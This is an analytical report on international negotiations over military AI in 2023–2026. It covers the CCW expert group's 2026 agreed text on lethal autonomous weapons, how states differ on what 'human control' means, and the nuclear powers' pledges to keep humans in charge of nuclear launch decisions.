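The REAIM column is a poor guide to these positions. Pakistan and South Korea both signed the Pathways text, but Pakistan wants new law, while South Korea has backed a restatement of existing law. Brazil did not sign, although its position on autonomous weapons is stricter than that of most countries that did.

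### The United States and China, 2023 to 2026

The overlap measure from the first section (shared items ÷ all items) can also be applied to endorsements of the summit texts. In 2023 both countries endorsed the Call to Action, so the overlap for that summit was 1/1. In 2024 only the United States endorsed the Blueprint, and the overlap fell to 0/1. In 2026 neither country endorsed the Pathways text, so the overlap is 0/0, which is undefined.

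The two governments agreed on something in 2023, however vague, but in 2026 they both stayed away, apparently for different reasons. A simpler measure that counted how often two states do the same thing would rate 2026 as highly as 2023, since the two governments acted alike both times.

At the UN in December 2024, the United States voted for the first resolution on military AI and China did not oppose it, so their positions were closer than they had been in Seoul three months earlier. A year later, the United States voted against two resolutions, one on autonomous weapons and one on military AI. China abstained on the first and did not oppose the second, which left it closer to the majority than the United States was.

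These votes may make China look more cooperative than it is. The resolutions place no limits on its armed forces, and China still prefers the CCW as a forum.

### Why a signature or a vote can mislead

Vote totals on the autonomous weapons resolution depend partly on attendance, so a change of five or ten votes from one year to the next means very little. In 2023 the resolution received 164 votes in committee and 152 in the full Assembly, three days before Christmas, but there is no sign that a dozen governments had changed their minds. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that the 2024 total rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada recorded votes in the second round.

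Governments often follow a regional group or a powerful partner, especially on subjects where they have no policy of their own. Belarus has voted with Russia on every resolution about autonomous weapons, but these votes are better evidence of its alliance than of its views on the technology. Bloc statements can also hide disagreement among members. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, called for a binding instrument in a 2021 paper to the CCW. Two years later India, a member, voted against a resolution that only requested a report.

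A state can accept everything a resolution says about the dangers of autonomous weapons and still abstain for a procedural reason: it does not want a second forum alongside the CCW. Abstentions fell from 15 in 2024, when the Assembly set up its own consultations, to seven in 2025, when it left the work to the CCW. The drop fits this explanation, but other things also changed in 2025, so it is suggestive at best.

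States can also vote differently on a paragraph and on the resolution that contains it. In 2025 Japan voted for one operative paragraph of a resolution on AI in nuclear command, then abstained on the resolution as a whole, according to UN General Assembly roll calls. A table of final votes alone would omit Japan's support for that paragraph.

The United States is still listed as a signatory from 2023 and 2024, but the administration that signed has left office. Its successor voted against the AI resolutions, though those votes may have less to do with AI than they seem to. In October 2026 the United States cast the only vote against a First Committee resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which 178 states supported. *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the same resolution passed without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025.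 A government that opposes a resolution like this would probably have opposed one on military AI whatever it thought of the technology.

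## What did 128 states agree on autonomous weapons in 2026?

In September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted a report that describes lethal autonomous weapons and lists rules and measures for them. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the same wording, which makes the report more direct evidence of overlap than any comparison of national texts.

The Dutch foreign minister gave the figure of 128 when announcing the agreement, The Express Tribune reported. It is the number of parties to the CCW. Consensus means only that no party present objected, so the figure overstates how many governments actively backed the text.

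### From guiding principles to a rolling text

The CCW's parties set up the expert group in 2016, after three rounds of informal meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles do not define an autonomous weapon.

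In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let states that want a treaty and states that oppose one work on the same document.

From 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, used a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of talks. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists six full or partial drafts on its page for the 2026 sessions alone. When the last session opened on 31 August, In den Bosch told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On the Friday evening he "stopped the clock", which in diplomacy means treating a meeting as still within its deadline,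 and the delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday.

### Which weapons the agreement covers

Paragraph 25 of the report contains the agreed description of autonomous weapons, which the group calls a "characterization". The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The final version describes a system by what it "is capable of".

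Just before the adoption, In den Bosch explained what these words meant, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September. The system's purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had considered proposals based on them but not adopted them. A government therefore could not exclude a drone that can find and attack targets by itself just because it bought the drone mainly for reconnaissance.

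There is an exception for attacks in which people have chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair gave the example of a particular formation that the attackers have identified. The exception does not apply if people choose only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack. Norway had tested the draft exception against examples three days earlier, according to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 1 September. It said the description would not cover a vehicle with a known number plate or a convoy moving down a particular road, but would cover three chosen enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield.

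Some delegations also wanted the exception to depend on whether people had decided the moment or circumstances of the attack. China objected that operators of passively triggered weapons, which date back to the First World War, can never know in advance when an attack will happen. A test based on timing would therefore have classified many simple weapons as autonomous. The chair's final explanation was based on who chose the targets and did not mention timing.

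The United States gave up little here, because Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction and uses a formation as its example. Russia seems to have moved further. Its 2024 definition excluded ordnance, whereas on the chair's reading, the group's description would cover a munition that searches for radars. But the group agreed only on a working description, without prejudice to future understandings, so Russia can keep its definition for other purposes.

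### What the agreement requires

The table compares the December 2025 draft with the final text. The right-hand column is based on accounts of the final text by the chair and other delegates.

| Element | Draft of December 2025 | Agreement of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that cannot comply with IHL | No use, and no making, stockpiling or transfer | Restrictions on use remain; the part on making and transfer is gone |
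| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which people exercise directly or indirectly |
| Legal reviews | Review new weapons and significant modifications | Review weapons; when to review modifications remains open |
| Understanding the weapon | Its abilities, limits and effects "are understood" | Its use and expected effects "can be understood" |
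| Accountability | Responsibility cannot pass to machines; states investigate possible violations | Measures on responsibility and accountability remain; their practical application needs more work |

States spent much of the last week debating the change in word order on the human role. Israel argued that "human judgment and control", read as a single idea, suggests that people must keep controlling a system while it operates. It wanted to leave room for judgement exercised earlier, for instance when people design the weapon or plan the mission. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 1 September, Pakistan replied that "control" without "human" in front of it could mean a machine controlling itself. Norway, which already regarded "human judgment and control" as "a major concession", was very sceptical of the new order but willing to accept it if the surrounding paragraphs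 made up for the loss.

They also disagreed about a clause in the chair's draft that let people exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" that the attack will comply with the law. Pakistan pointed out that a commander could meet this requirement by judging in good faith that the attack was lawful, even if nobody could then restrain the weapon. Norway objected that IHL requires constant care, so the commander may have to judge again when circumstances change. Singapore defended deciding in advance, citing air defence, where a missile arrives within seconds and nobody has time to intervene. Both positions have merit, because a rule that suits a ship's gun could be far too loose for a drone that searches for six hours.

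The draft also listed ways to exercise control, such as limits on target types, duration and area. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered these a minimum for every autonomous weapon, while Israel saw them as examples from which a state could choose. By September the chair had dropped one of the most concrete items, a limit on how many attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it back.

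The wording changed from "are understood" to "can be understood." According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, In den Bosch explained that a state can hardly guarantee understanding, so it should make sure that understanding is possible. That is reasonable drafting, but a state could now give a well-documented weapon to a crew that had never opened the manual and still satisfy this sentence. Preventing that would depend on the separate provisions on training.

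### What the group removed

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. The debates show who pressed for what, although the chair settled some wording in informal meetings.

| What went | Who objected to it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Russia and the United States; Turkey and the UAE wanted softer wording | The terms are unclear, or IHL contains no such standard |
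| Applying the elements in design and development | Russia and the United States | It repeats the duty of legal review, or leaves unclear what states must do |
| Ethical considerations | Israel | It mixes too many ideas in one provision |
| References to international law in general | Israel; the United States proposed narrower wording | It brings in duties from outside the law of armed conflict |
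| Making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons | Turkey | IHL governs the use of weapons, not their production |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Russia and the United States | Ordinary reviews already cover it, or the threshold is wrong |
| Limits on systems changing their own mission parameters | Israel | Lawful updates can happen without a person |

The last two rows are based on France's account. A week after the adoption, France listed both subjects among the elements that were absent and needed more discussion. Limits on mission parameters were still in the draft on the final afternoon, so the group probably cut them that evening. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

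The later text probably also drops a human check on the targets a system selects. The December draft called for a person to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. Israel wanted to keep only the part about a responsible chain of command. Panama later regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

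On 3 September, In den Bosch removed the paragraph banning the making and transfer of unlawful weapons and left the subject for future negotiations. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. ICRC (2026) had listed the paragraph in August among the prohibitions to preserve. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted its removal but did not block the report.

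Human Rights Watch also says that the group narrowed the scope to IHL alone, but the scope may not have narrowed that far. The chair afterwards described the requirement as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is close to American wording from the talks. Norway's delegate had said that this phrase would still include human rights law wherever it applies in war. Israel preferred to refer only to IHL but was also open to the phrase, presumably because Israel reads it more narrowly than Norway does.

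The December draft did not include predictability or the three related terms. The chair had restored them by the summer, which Stop Killer Robots welcomed, but the group then removed them again, so the final report matches the December draft on this point. Pakistan considered all four terms essential to the link between control and accountability.

According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 2 September, Pakistan argued that a commander must judge an attack by its anticipated effects, and can do so only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable. It said the weapon must also be reliable, meaning that it behaves the same way each time, or the commander's judgement is worth little. It added that if something goes wrong, investigators cannot establish who was responsible unless they can trace and explain what the system did. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone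 warfare than almost any other state, called the requirements for predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense".

### Why the United States opposed words it uses at home

The Pentagon's principles include "traceable" and "reliable", and NSPM-11 requires reliability. The United States and Turkey have both endorsed NATO's principles, which include explainability, traceability and reliability. So it is unlikely that either government finds these ideas incomprehensible or harmful.

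The American delegate argued that there should be no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" because IHL contains no such norm. The United States proposed instead that states test a weapon to assess its reliability, and that they connect this to the rules on attack. It was therefore willing to mention reliability as something engineers measure, but not as a separate standard.

The report is not legally binding, but its wording can become the starting point for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots told the group that it wanted to keep these terms as a basis for international rules that go beyond existing law. A government that opposes such rules had good reason to remove the terms early.

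Some delegations had technical doubts. Turkey argued that nobody can guarantee that a learning system will be absolutely predictable. Britain said that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing an AI system's data and decision logic, but that readers might take it to mean tracing a weapon back to a responsible person. It suggested relying on "explainable" and adding "sufficiently" before "predictable", according to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon. Australia, Singapore and France supported a similar qualifier. One extra word would have met most of these doubts, so they do not explain why the terms disappeared altogether.

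The United States probably also wanted to stay free to change course, as in the dispute with Anthropic, because changing a common text would require everyone else's agreement. This explanation is consistent with the legal one, and American delegates would have had little reason to state it openly.

Russia's motives are clearer. It told the group that it did not understand how the terms would apply in practice and offered to help define them, but it has long objected to most of them as subjective. It also wanted to delete a paragraph on investigating possible violations, calling the paragraph an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs. Pakistan answered that the paragraph left every state free to design its own procedure.

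### How Turkey accepted the text and narrowed it

A state that joins a consensus can put on record how it understands the text. Turkey did this at length on the final afternoon. Its statement has six main points:

- The elements create no new legal obligations and do not change existing ones.
- "Must" reflects only duties that a state already has, and each state follows it only as far as its own obligations go.
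- Accepting the wording does not mean accepting that it reflects customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.
- "Control and human judgment" is not a new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.
- The group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, or the basis for one.
- States do not have to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

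The second point matters most for legal reviews. France must already review new weapons as a party to Additional Protocol I, which Turkey has not joined. On Turkey's reading, the sentence saying that states "must" conduct reviews therefore creates no new obligation for Turkey. Both governments accepted the sentence, but failing to review a new drone would breach France's obligations and arguably not Turkey's.

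Ukraine disputed the importance of the protocol during the talks. It noted that some states outside the protocol have effective reviews while some parties have none, and it described review as an emerging standard for all states. Practice may well be heading that way, but Turkey's statement makes it harder to cite Turkey's acceptance of the report as evidence for such a standard.

The drafts never required anyone to hand over source code. The December version encouraged only a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews and allowed for national security and commercial secrets. Turkey probably raised the point about source code to guard against later demands, since examining a weapon's software would be the easiest way to test a claim about how it selects targets.

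Turkey was more open about its reservations than most, but its reading is not unusual. By Turkey's account, the chair had explained that the text restates existing obligations and creates no new ones. Russia said at a meeting the following week that its position on regulation had not changed. According to United Nations transcripts of that meeting, Panama also stressed that the elements are not binding, but for the opposite reason. It did not want anyone to use the weaker text to dilute existing law.

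### How much overlap the consensus shows

The United States, Russia and China would score 1, the maximum, on the overlap measure from the first section, because each accepted every sentence of this report. A hypothetical case gives a less favorable result.

Suppose a commander sends ten armed drones to search a stretch of road for six hours and destroy any vehicle of a certain type. The night before, engineers updated the software that recognises vehicles. Nobody will watch the drones after they leave.

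The description that all three governments have now agreed on covers these drones, because the people involved chose only a class of targets. The governments also agree that the attack must comply with IHL and that control and human judgement are needed. They have not agreed whether the limits on time and area provide enough control, or whether someone should have reviewed the update. The United States would apply its own approval procedure. Russia leaves the form of control to each state and could approve the attack without contradicting anything it accepted. How China would handle such a case is unclear, because it has published no procedure for one.

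So the report shows that states agree in substance on what to call the weapon and on the law that governs its use, but their agreement on whether this attack may go ahead is mostly in wording.

### The review conference of November 2026

The group made two recommendations to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The group asked the parties to endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and to decide by consensus how the work should continue.

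Support for treaty negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025). By August 2026 the number was over 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Human Rights Watch counted 76 states after the September session. Seventy of these were CCW parties, or 55 per cent of the 128.

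At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria said another mandate only to deliberate would not solve anything. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate. Switzerland aimed for a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political elements. Panama proposed cutting the meetings to five days a year if the group was only going to repeat itself.

Russia and the United States opposed binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, while the United States suggested a mandate of several years with more sessions and specialist subgroups, and acknowledged that the group might develop an instrument. The United States also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply IHL to these weapons. India, which also preferred further deliberation,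 suggested that states use the meetings to compare how they are carrying out the agreed elements at home.

In November a majority called for a binding protocol, but Russia and the United States objected. The parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and Arab News reported that they had committed to developing rules by 2028. "Elaborate" goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group only had to formulate elements. But governments that want a treaty and governments that don't could both accept this wording, because "an instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration, and "by consensus" lets any party block either one.

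### Whether this is progress

One reason to call the outcome progress is that the states agreed on a description of the weapons. The American delegate said that consensus on this had "long eluded" the group, and without it Russia had an argument against discussing bans. Because the description focuses on capability, governments cannot easily avoid it by relabelling a weapon. The agreement that control and human judgement are needed, though weakened, also goes further than stating that IHL applies.

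The deletions may not be final. France and the United States both described the review of modified weapons as unresolved, though they disagreed about the wording in September. Human Rights Watch sharply criticised the deletions but still judged the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

However, the report doesn't require any government to withdraw a weapon, change an order or publish anything. Its "must" requirements mostly repeat existing law, and the group cut much of what would have gone beyond it. States took three years to reach this point and have given themselves about two more. Meanwhile, Russia is going ahead with its new drones and the Pentagon with its Autonomous Warfare Command.

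The sceptics have the stronger argument if progress means a change in what armed forces may do. The supporters are right that negotiators now have a common text to amend, and that the largest military powers helped to write it. But this matters only if the next round adds duties that some of these powers do not already accept.

If it fails, the states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had produced too little for them. Both treaties contain much clearer prohibitions than CCW members could agree on, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. South Africa and South Korea have warned against splitting the talks between several forums.

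## Do states mean the same thing by human control?

The United States, Russia, China and the European governments all accept that people must have some part in the use of autonomous weapons. They describe that part in different words, and even governments that use the same phrase can disagree about whether an army may launch a particular weapon.

### The wordings side by side

| Who uses it | Wording | How they explain it |
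|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Commanders and operators exercise judgement, and technical limits can put it into effect |
| Austria, Brazil, the Netherlands and many other supporters of binding rules | "Meaningful human control" | People control how a weapon selects and attacks targets, though most don't ask for constant supervision |
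| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Live supervision or limits set in advance, depending on the situation |
| France | No "fully autonomous" weapons, though partially autonomous ones are acceptable | Commanders set the limits, and control can be direct or indirect |
| Russia | "Human control" | Each state chooses the forms and methods |
| China | "Human control" | People can suspend the weapon "at any time" |
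| CCW expert group, 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | People exercise control directly or indirectly |

The United States deliberately uses "judgment" instead of "control", since a person can exercise judgement long before an attack. At the talks on the morning of 1 September 2026, the American delegate said that control and judgement "are not and should not be legal rules or standards", according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate added that automated controls inside weapons have put human judgements into effect for decades. On this view, a timer that destroys a munition after four hours is a form of control. Britain took a similar position that afternoon, calling human mechanisms of control only one facet of a broader set.

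The official texts have moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control." Sweden and Belgium reminded the group that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was already a compromise for them, but the group then weakened that phrase too. According to Digital Watch, a November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate control. By December 2025, the chair's draft said only that such control was needed. Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), and added that the substance mattered more than the term.

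### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A promise to keep autonomous weapons under human control covers only the weapons a government counts as autonomous. In July 2026, Tan complained that no one could agree on what the term means. The CCW group's working description followed two months later, but national definitions still differ.

The United States defines autonomous weapons broadly, while Russia's definition excludes all ordnance. France calls a weapon "fully autonomous" only if it could change its own rules of engagement. A drone that picked and attacked targets all day under fixed rules would still be partially autonomous under the French definition.

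China has changed what its definition covers. In 2018, it told the CCW group that lethal autonomous weapons have five characteristics. *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) applies almost the same five to a smaller set, the "unacceptable" weapons that states might ban.

### China's five criteria

The table applies the criteria to an old anti-personnel mine and to a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target. The mine is a useful test of how broad the criteria are because most people would not call it an autonomous weapon.

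| Criterion | China's explanation, shortened | Old anti-personnel mine | Loitering munition with no link to its operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Sufficient lethal payload and means | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Yes, once laid | Yes, once launched |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes | Yes, until its fuel runs out |
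| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Yes | No, if it attacks only one class of vehicle |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No, if its software is fixed |

China suggests a ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics", one of which is the ability to learn. A landmine kills whoever steps on it and nobody can call it back, but the ban would not cover it because it cannot learn.

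Several of the criteria are hard to meet even on their own. If launching a weapon counts as part of the task, every weapon has some human intervention during "the entire process", because somebody always launches it. An army could also say that its weapon's learning did not exceed human expectations, because it had expected the weapon to learn. No weapon in service is known to have all five characteristics, and hardly any army would want one, since it might attack the army's own troops. IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little even where it applied.

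China defends drawing the line here by arguing that an attack involves several steps, from observation to action, and that autonomy in some of them does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate. It says a general ban could therefore weaken legitimate defence, and could restrict peaceful uses of the same technology. China also values autonomy because it makes weapons less dependent on outside support and more likely to survive in battle. It says the technology is still developing, and it invites more specific tests for autonomy and evolution.

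These are fair arguments against banning all autonomy, but they are not reasons to ban only weapons that have all five characteristics. For example, an indiscriminate weapon that nobody can stop is no more useful for legitimate defence if it cannot learn.

Self-interest probably explains some of it. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) points out that the five-part test leaves out many systems that Beijing is developing. China followed a similar pattern in April 2018, when it called for a ban only on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same day, its air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). An analysis on Lawfare warned that such a ban could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise other autonomous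 weapons.

China's rule for "acceptable" weapons is much stricter, at least as written. Such weapons must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this would exclude any weapon that loses contact with its operator. But China leaves the specific measures to each country, and its recent proposals are less strict. On 1 September 2026, it suggested that developers add deactivation and self-destruction features "as needed", according to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon.

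### What the terms leave open

None of these wordings contains a number. The ICRC noted that even the CCW group's more detailed list of measures set no maximum area or time. The September debates show how far apart governments are on the points that would decide a real case:

- **When a person has to act.** Czechia counts choices that people make during legal review, testing and preparation. Sri Lanka wants real-time control and called the word "indirect" a "critical legal loophole".
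- **Which targets are allowed.** The ICRC wanted to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. That would exclude, for example, a house that is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it. China was willing to mention limits on types of target.
- **How large an area, and for how long.** China wanted to delete the references to scale, duration and geographical scope. The United States said that IHL "does not abstractly impose time limits" on how long a weapon operates.
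- **What the person has to know.** Australia wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement, according to United Nations transcripts. Russia objected to using the expected effects of an attack as a test of proper control, and asked who would decide whether a forecast had been correct.
- **Whether anyone must be able to stop the weapon.** Ireland wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. India replied that deactivation may not always be possible, and Finland that every weapon has a point of no return.

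### First case: a munition that nobody can call back

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition that has no link to its operator. It is set to search 20 square kilometres for four hours and strike any vehicle that matches a certain class of air-defence system. A car could cross that area, a square about 4.5 kilometres wide, in seven minutes, so what the commander knew at launch may be badly out of date by the fourth hour. By then a target's crew might have surrendered, or the vehicle might be parked next to a clinic.

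The table is a reading of each government's published position, since none of them has ruled on this exact case.

| State | Would it permit the munition? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | Its definition excludes ordnance, and each state chooses its form of control |
| Netherlands | Probably | The type of target and the area are defined, and the Dutch do not insist on recall |
| France | Probably | The munition cannot change its own rules, but the commander must be able to anticipate its effects |
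| United States | Possibly, after senior review | The limits on time and area help; the lack of any way to deactivate it is a problem |
| United Kingdom | No answer | Limits set in advance can be enough, but Britain has published no maximum |
| China | No answer | The munition is neither "unacceptable" nor "acceptable" |
| Ireland | Probably not | Nobody could act on a new judgement during the flight |
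| Austria | Probably not | A single authorisation before the attack is not enough |
| Sri Lanka | No | There is no real-time control |

The Netherlands and Austria both speak of meaningful human control, but they disagree about what it requires. For the Netherlands, the decision to launch can be enough, even if it is the only authorisation a human gives. Austria told the group that it could not accept any wording under which a "one-off" authorisation would be sufficient.

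The American answer depends on the "governable" principle of 2020, which requires an off switch. This munition has none, so a strict reviewer would reject it. But in September the United States proposed measures to suspend or cancel an attack only "to the extent feasible", and the Pentagon could argue that a radio link is not feasible where the enemy is jamming signals. If the munition recognises vehicles by their radar emissions without using AI, the principle may not apply.

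China's paper divides autonomous weapons into two categories, unacceptable and acceptable, and the munition fits neither. It does not kill indiscriminately or learn, so it lacks two of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. But people cannot suspend it at any time, so it is not acceptable either. The paper gives no rule for such a weapon.

The CCW group's agreed text does not settle the matter either. It covers the munition, just as it covered the ten drones searching a road, but it does not specify whether the limits on time and area are enough.

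Ireland's proposal shows how hard it is to fix this by drafting. Ireland wanted people to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore and Finland feared that this phrase implied constant control, and Germany suggested deleting it. Norway read it more narrowly, as meaning that people need the capacity only at the moments when the law requires them to judge again. On Norway's reading, the munition might be acceptable over an empty desert but not over a town.

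A working data link would remove much of the disagreement. The munition could meet China's standard for acceptable weapons and the American "governable" principle, and Austria and Ireland would have less to object to, though Sri Lanka would still want somebody to supervise the attack. But an enemy is likely to protect its air-defence units with jamming, so the link could fail soon after launch. Turkey argued in the talks that weapons must keep enough autonomy to complete their missions when communications are degraded. Governments would have to say what the munition should do when it loses the signal. Returning or destroying itself would satisfy the stricter states, but continuing the attack would revive the original disagreement.

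### Second case: 20 seconds per target

Suppose software proposes targets to an operator, who has 20 seconds to approve or reject each one. At that pace, one person can approve 180 strikes in an hour.

Nearly all the wordings seem to allow this, because a human makes every decision. Directive 3000.09 would not require a senior review. Russia and China can both point to a person in control, and France can hardly call the system fully autonomous. The system even formally meets Sri Lanka's demand for real-time supervision.

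Whether the requirement is met in substance depends on what the operator can learn in 20 seconds. That may be enough to check a tank on a clear video image, but it is unlikely to be enough to establish who is inside a house. Bangladesh warned that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria objected to "nominal or ineffective" involvement. Both were speaking about autonomous weapons, but their objection applies to this operator too. Czechia said that the legal assessment must not pass to another autonomous system, and an operator who approves everything on the screen has arguably let that happen. None of these governments specified a minimum time.

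The case may also fall outside the CCW talks, because the agreed description covers systems that can attack "without intervention by a human being operating the system", and here a human intervenes every time. But the description depends on what a system can do, so the software and weapon together might count as an autonomous weapon if the software could send targets straight to the weapon with the approval step switched off. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) similarly suggests that sensors and analysis software might fall within the description simply because they could feed into such an attack. It is unclear whether the group intended this.

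The two cases suggest that a human click is a poor test of human control. The commander who launched the munition may have spent a day studying the area and the target, and the munition destroys at most one or two vehicles. The operator with 20 seconds may be responsible for hundreds of strikes and know almost nothing about any of them. Yet the munition is the one that worries the treaty supporters, and most of the wordings permit the targeting software.

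### Is the vagueness useful?

Many governments defend flexible wording because military situations differ. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where nobody has time to approve each shot. Czechia used a similar example to argue against capping the number of attacks, since a defensive system may have to fire many times in a short period. France said that not every restriction on a weapon is necessary in every context.

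The law of war already uses terms that have no precise definition. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" civilian harm, and no treaty sets a numerical threshold for either. Ukraine told the group that leaving a term undefined "can be a deliberate strategy", provided that states do so knowingly. It also warned that some actors could exploit the lack of a definition.

Courts have used real cases to work out what a reasonable commander would have done, as Ukraine itself noted when it cited the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. No court has done the same for "control and human judgment", and several governments insist that the phrase is not a legal standard, which weakens the comparison with existing law. At the preparatory meeting for the review conference, Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations transcript,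 and the munition case suggests that such differences already exist.

Stop Killer Robots argued that the required level of control should always be the same, namely sufficient, while the measures for achieving it may vary. This distinction is sensible and answers the point about air defence, since a short engagement against incoming missiles needs different measures from a long search over land. But it doesn't establish what level is sufficient, which is what the Netherlands and Austria disagree about.

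States could also agree on figures for particular kinds of weapon, as they have done before under the same convention. Its amended protocol on landmines, to which the United States, Russia and China are all parties, requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct within 30 days. In September the American delegate borrowed from that protocol, but from the looser article on other scattered mines, which requires self-destruction only "to the extent feasible". A single limit for every autonomous weapon would be a bad idea, for the reasons Singapore and Czechia gave. A maximum flight time for munitions that nobody can recall would be much easier to justify, and setting one would force governments to say whether four hours is too long.

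## Do the nuclear powers agree to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons?

The United States, Britain and France have jointly promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 China and the United States affirmed a shorter version. This principle is often called the clearest agreement between rivals on military AI. The other five nuclear-armed states (Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) do not appear to have published an equivalent promise about AI.

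### The wording from 2022 to 2024

The three Western nuclear powers (the United States, the United Kingdom and France) promised in July 2022 to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Their joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) described this as long-standing policy.

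The Biden administration published its own version that October in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), promising to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

The United States then tried to get other countries to adopt the sentence. It put nearly the same words into the first draft of the Political Declaration in February 2023, but the version that other states began endorsing that November omits them. The sentence appeared again in the 2024 REAIM text, which China did not sign. In May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

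China made one six months later, on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that this was the first time China had taken this position. Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point, so the agreement does not rest on the American account alone.

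Biden and Xi affirmed a "need" for human control, which is a little weaker than the Western promise that "we will maintain" it. They also gave up very little, since neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, as Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called the principle "a good place to start".

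### What the other nuclear powers have said

The remaining governments have mostly said who decides, without mentioning AI.

| State | Published position |
|---|---|
| Russia | The president takes the decision, under the nuclear doctrine of 2024 |
| India | Only the Nuclear Command Authority's political council, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise use, under the doctrine of 2003 |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, controls the weapons |
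| Israel | None; it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un has the decisive powers, but a 2022 law orders an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers the command system |

North Korea's law comes closest to contradicting the pledge. However, the word "automatic" in the law may only mean that officers have standing orders to fire. The law does not mention a computer that could launch the missiles.

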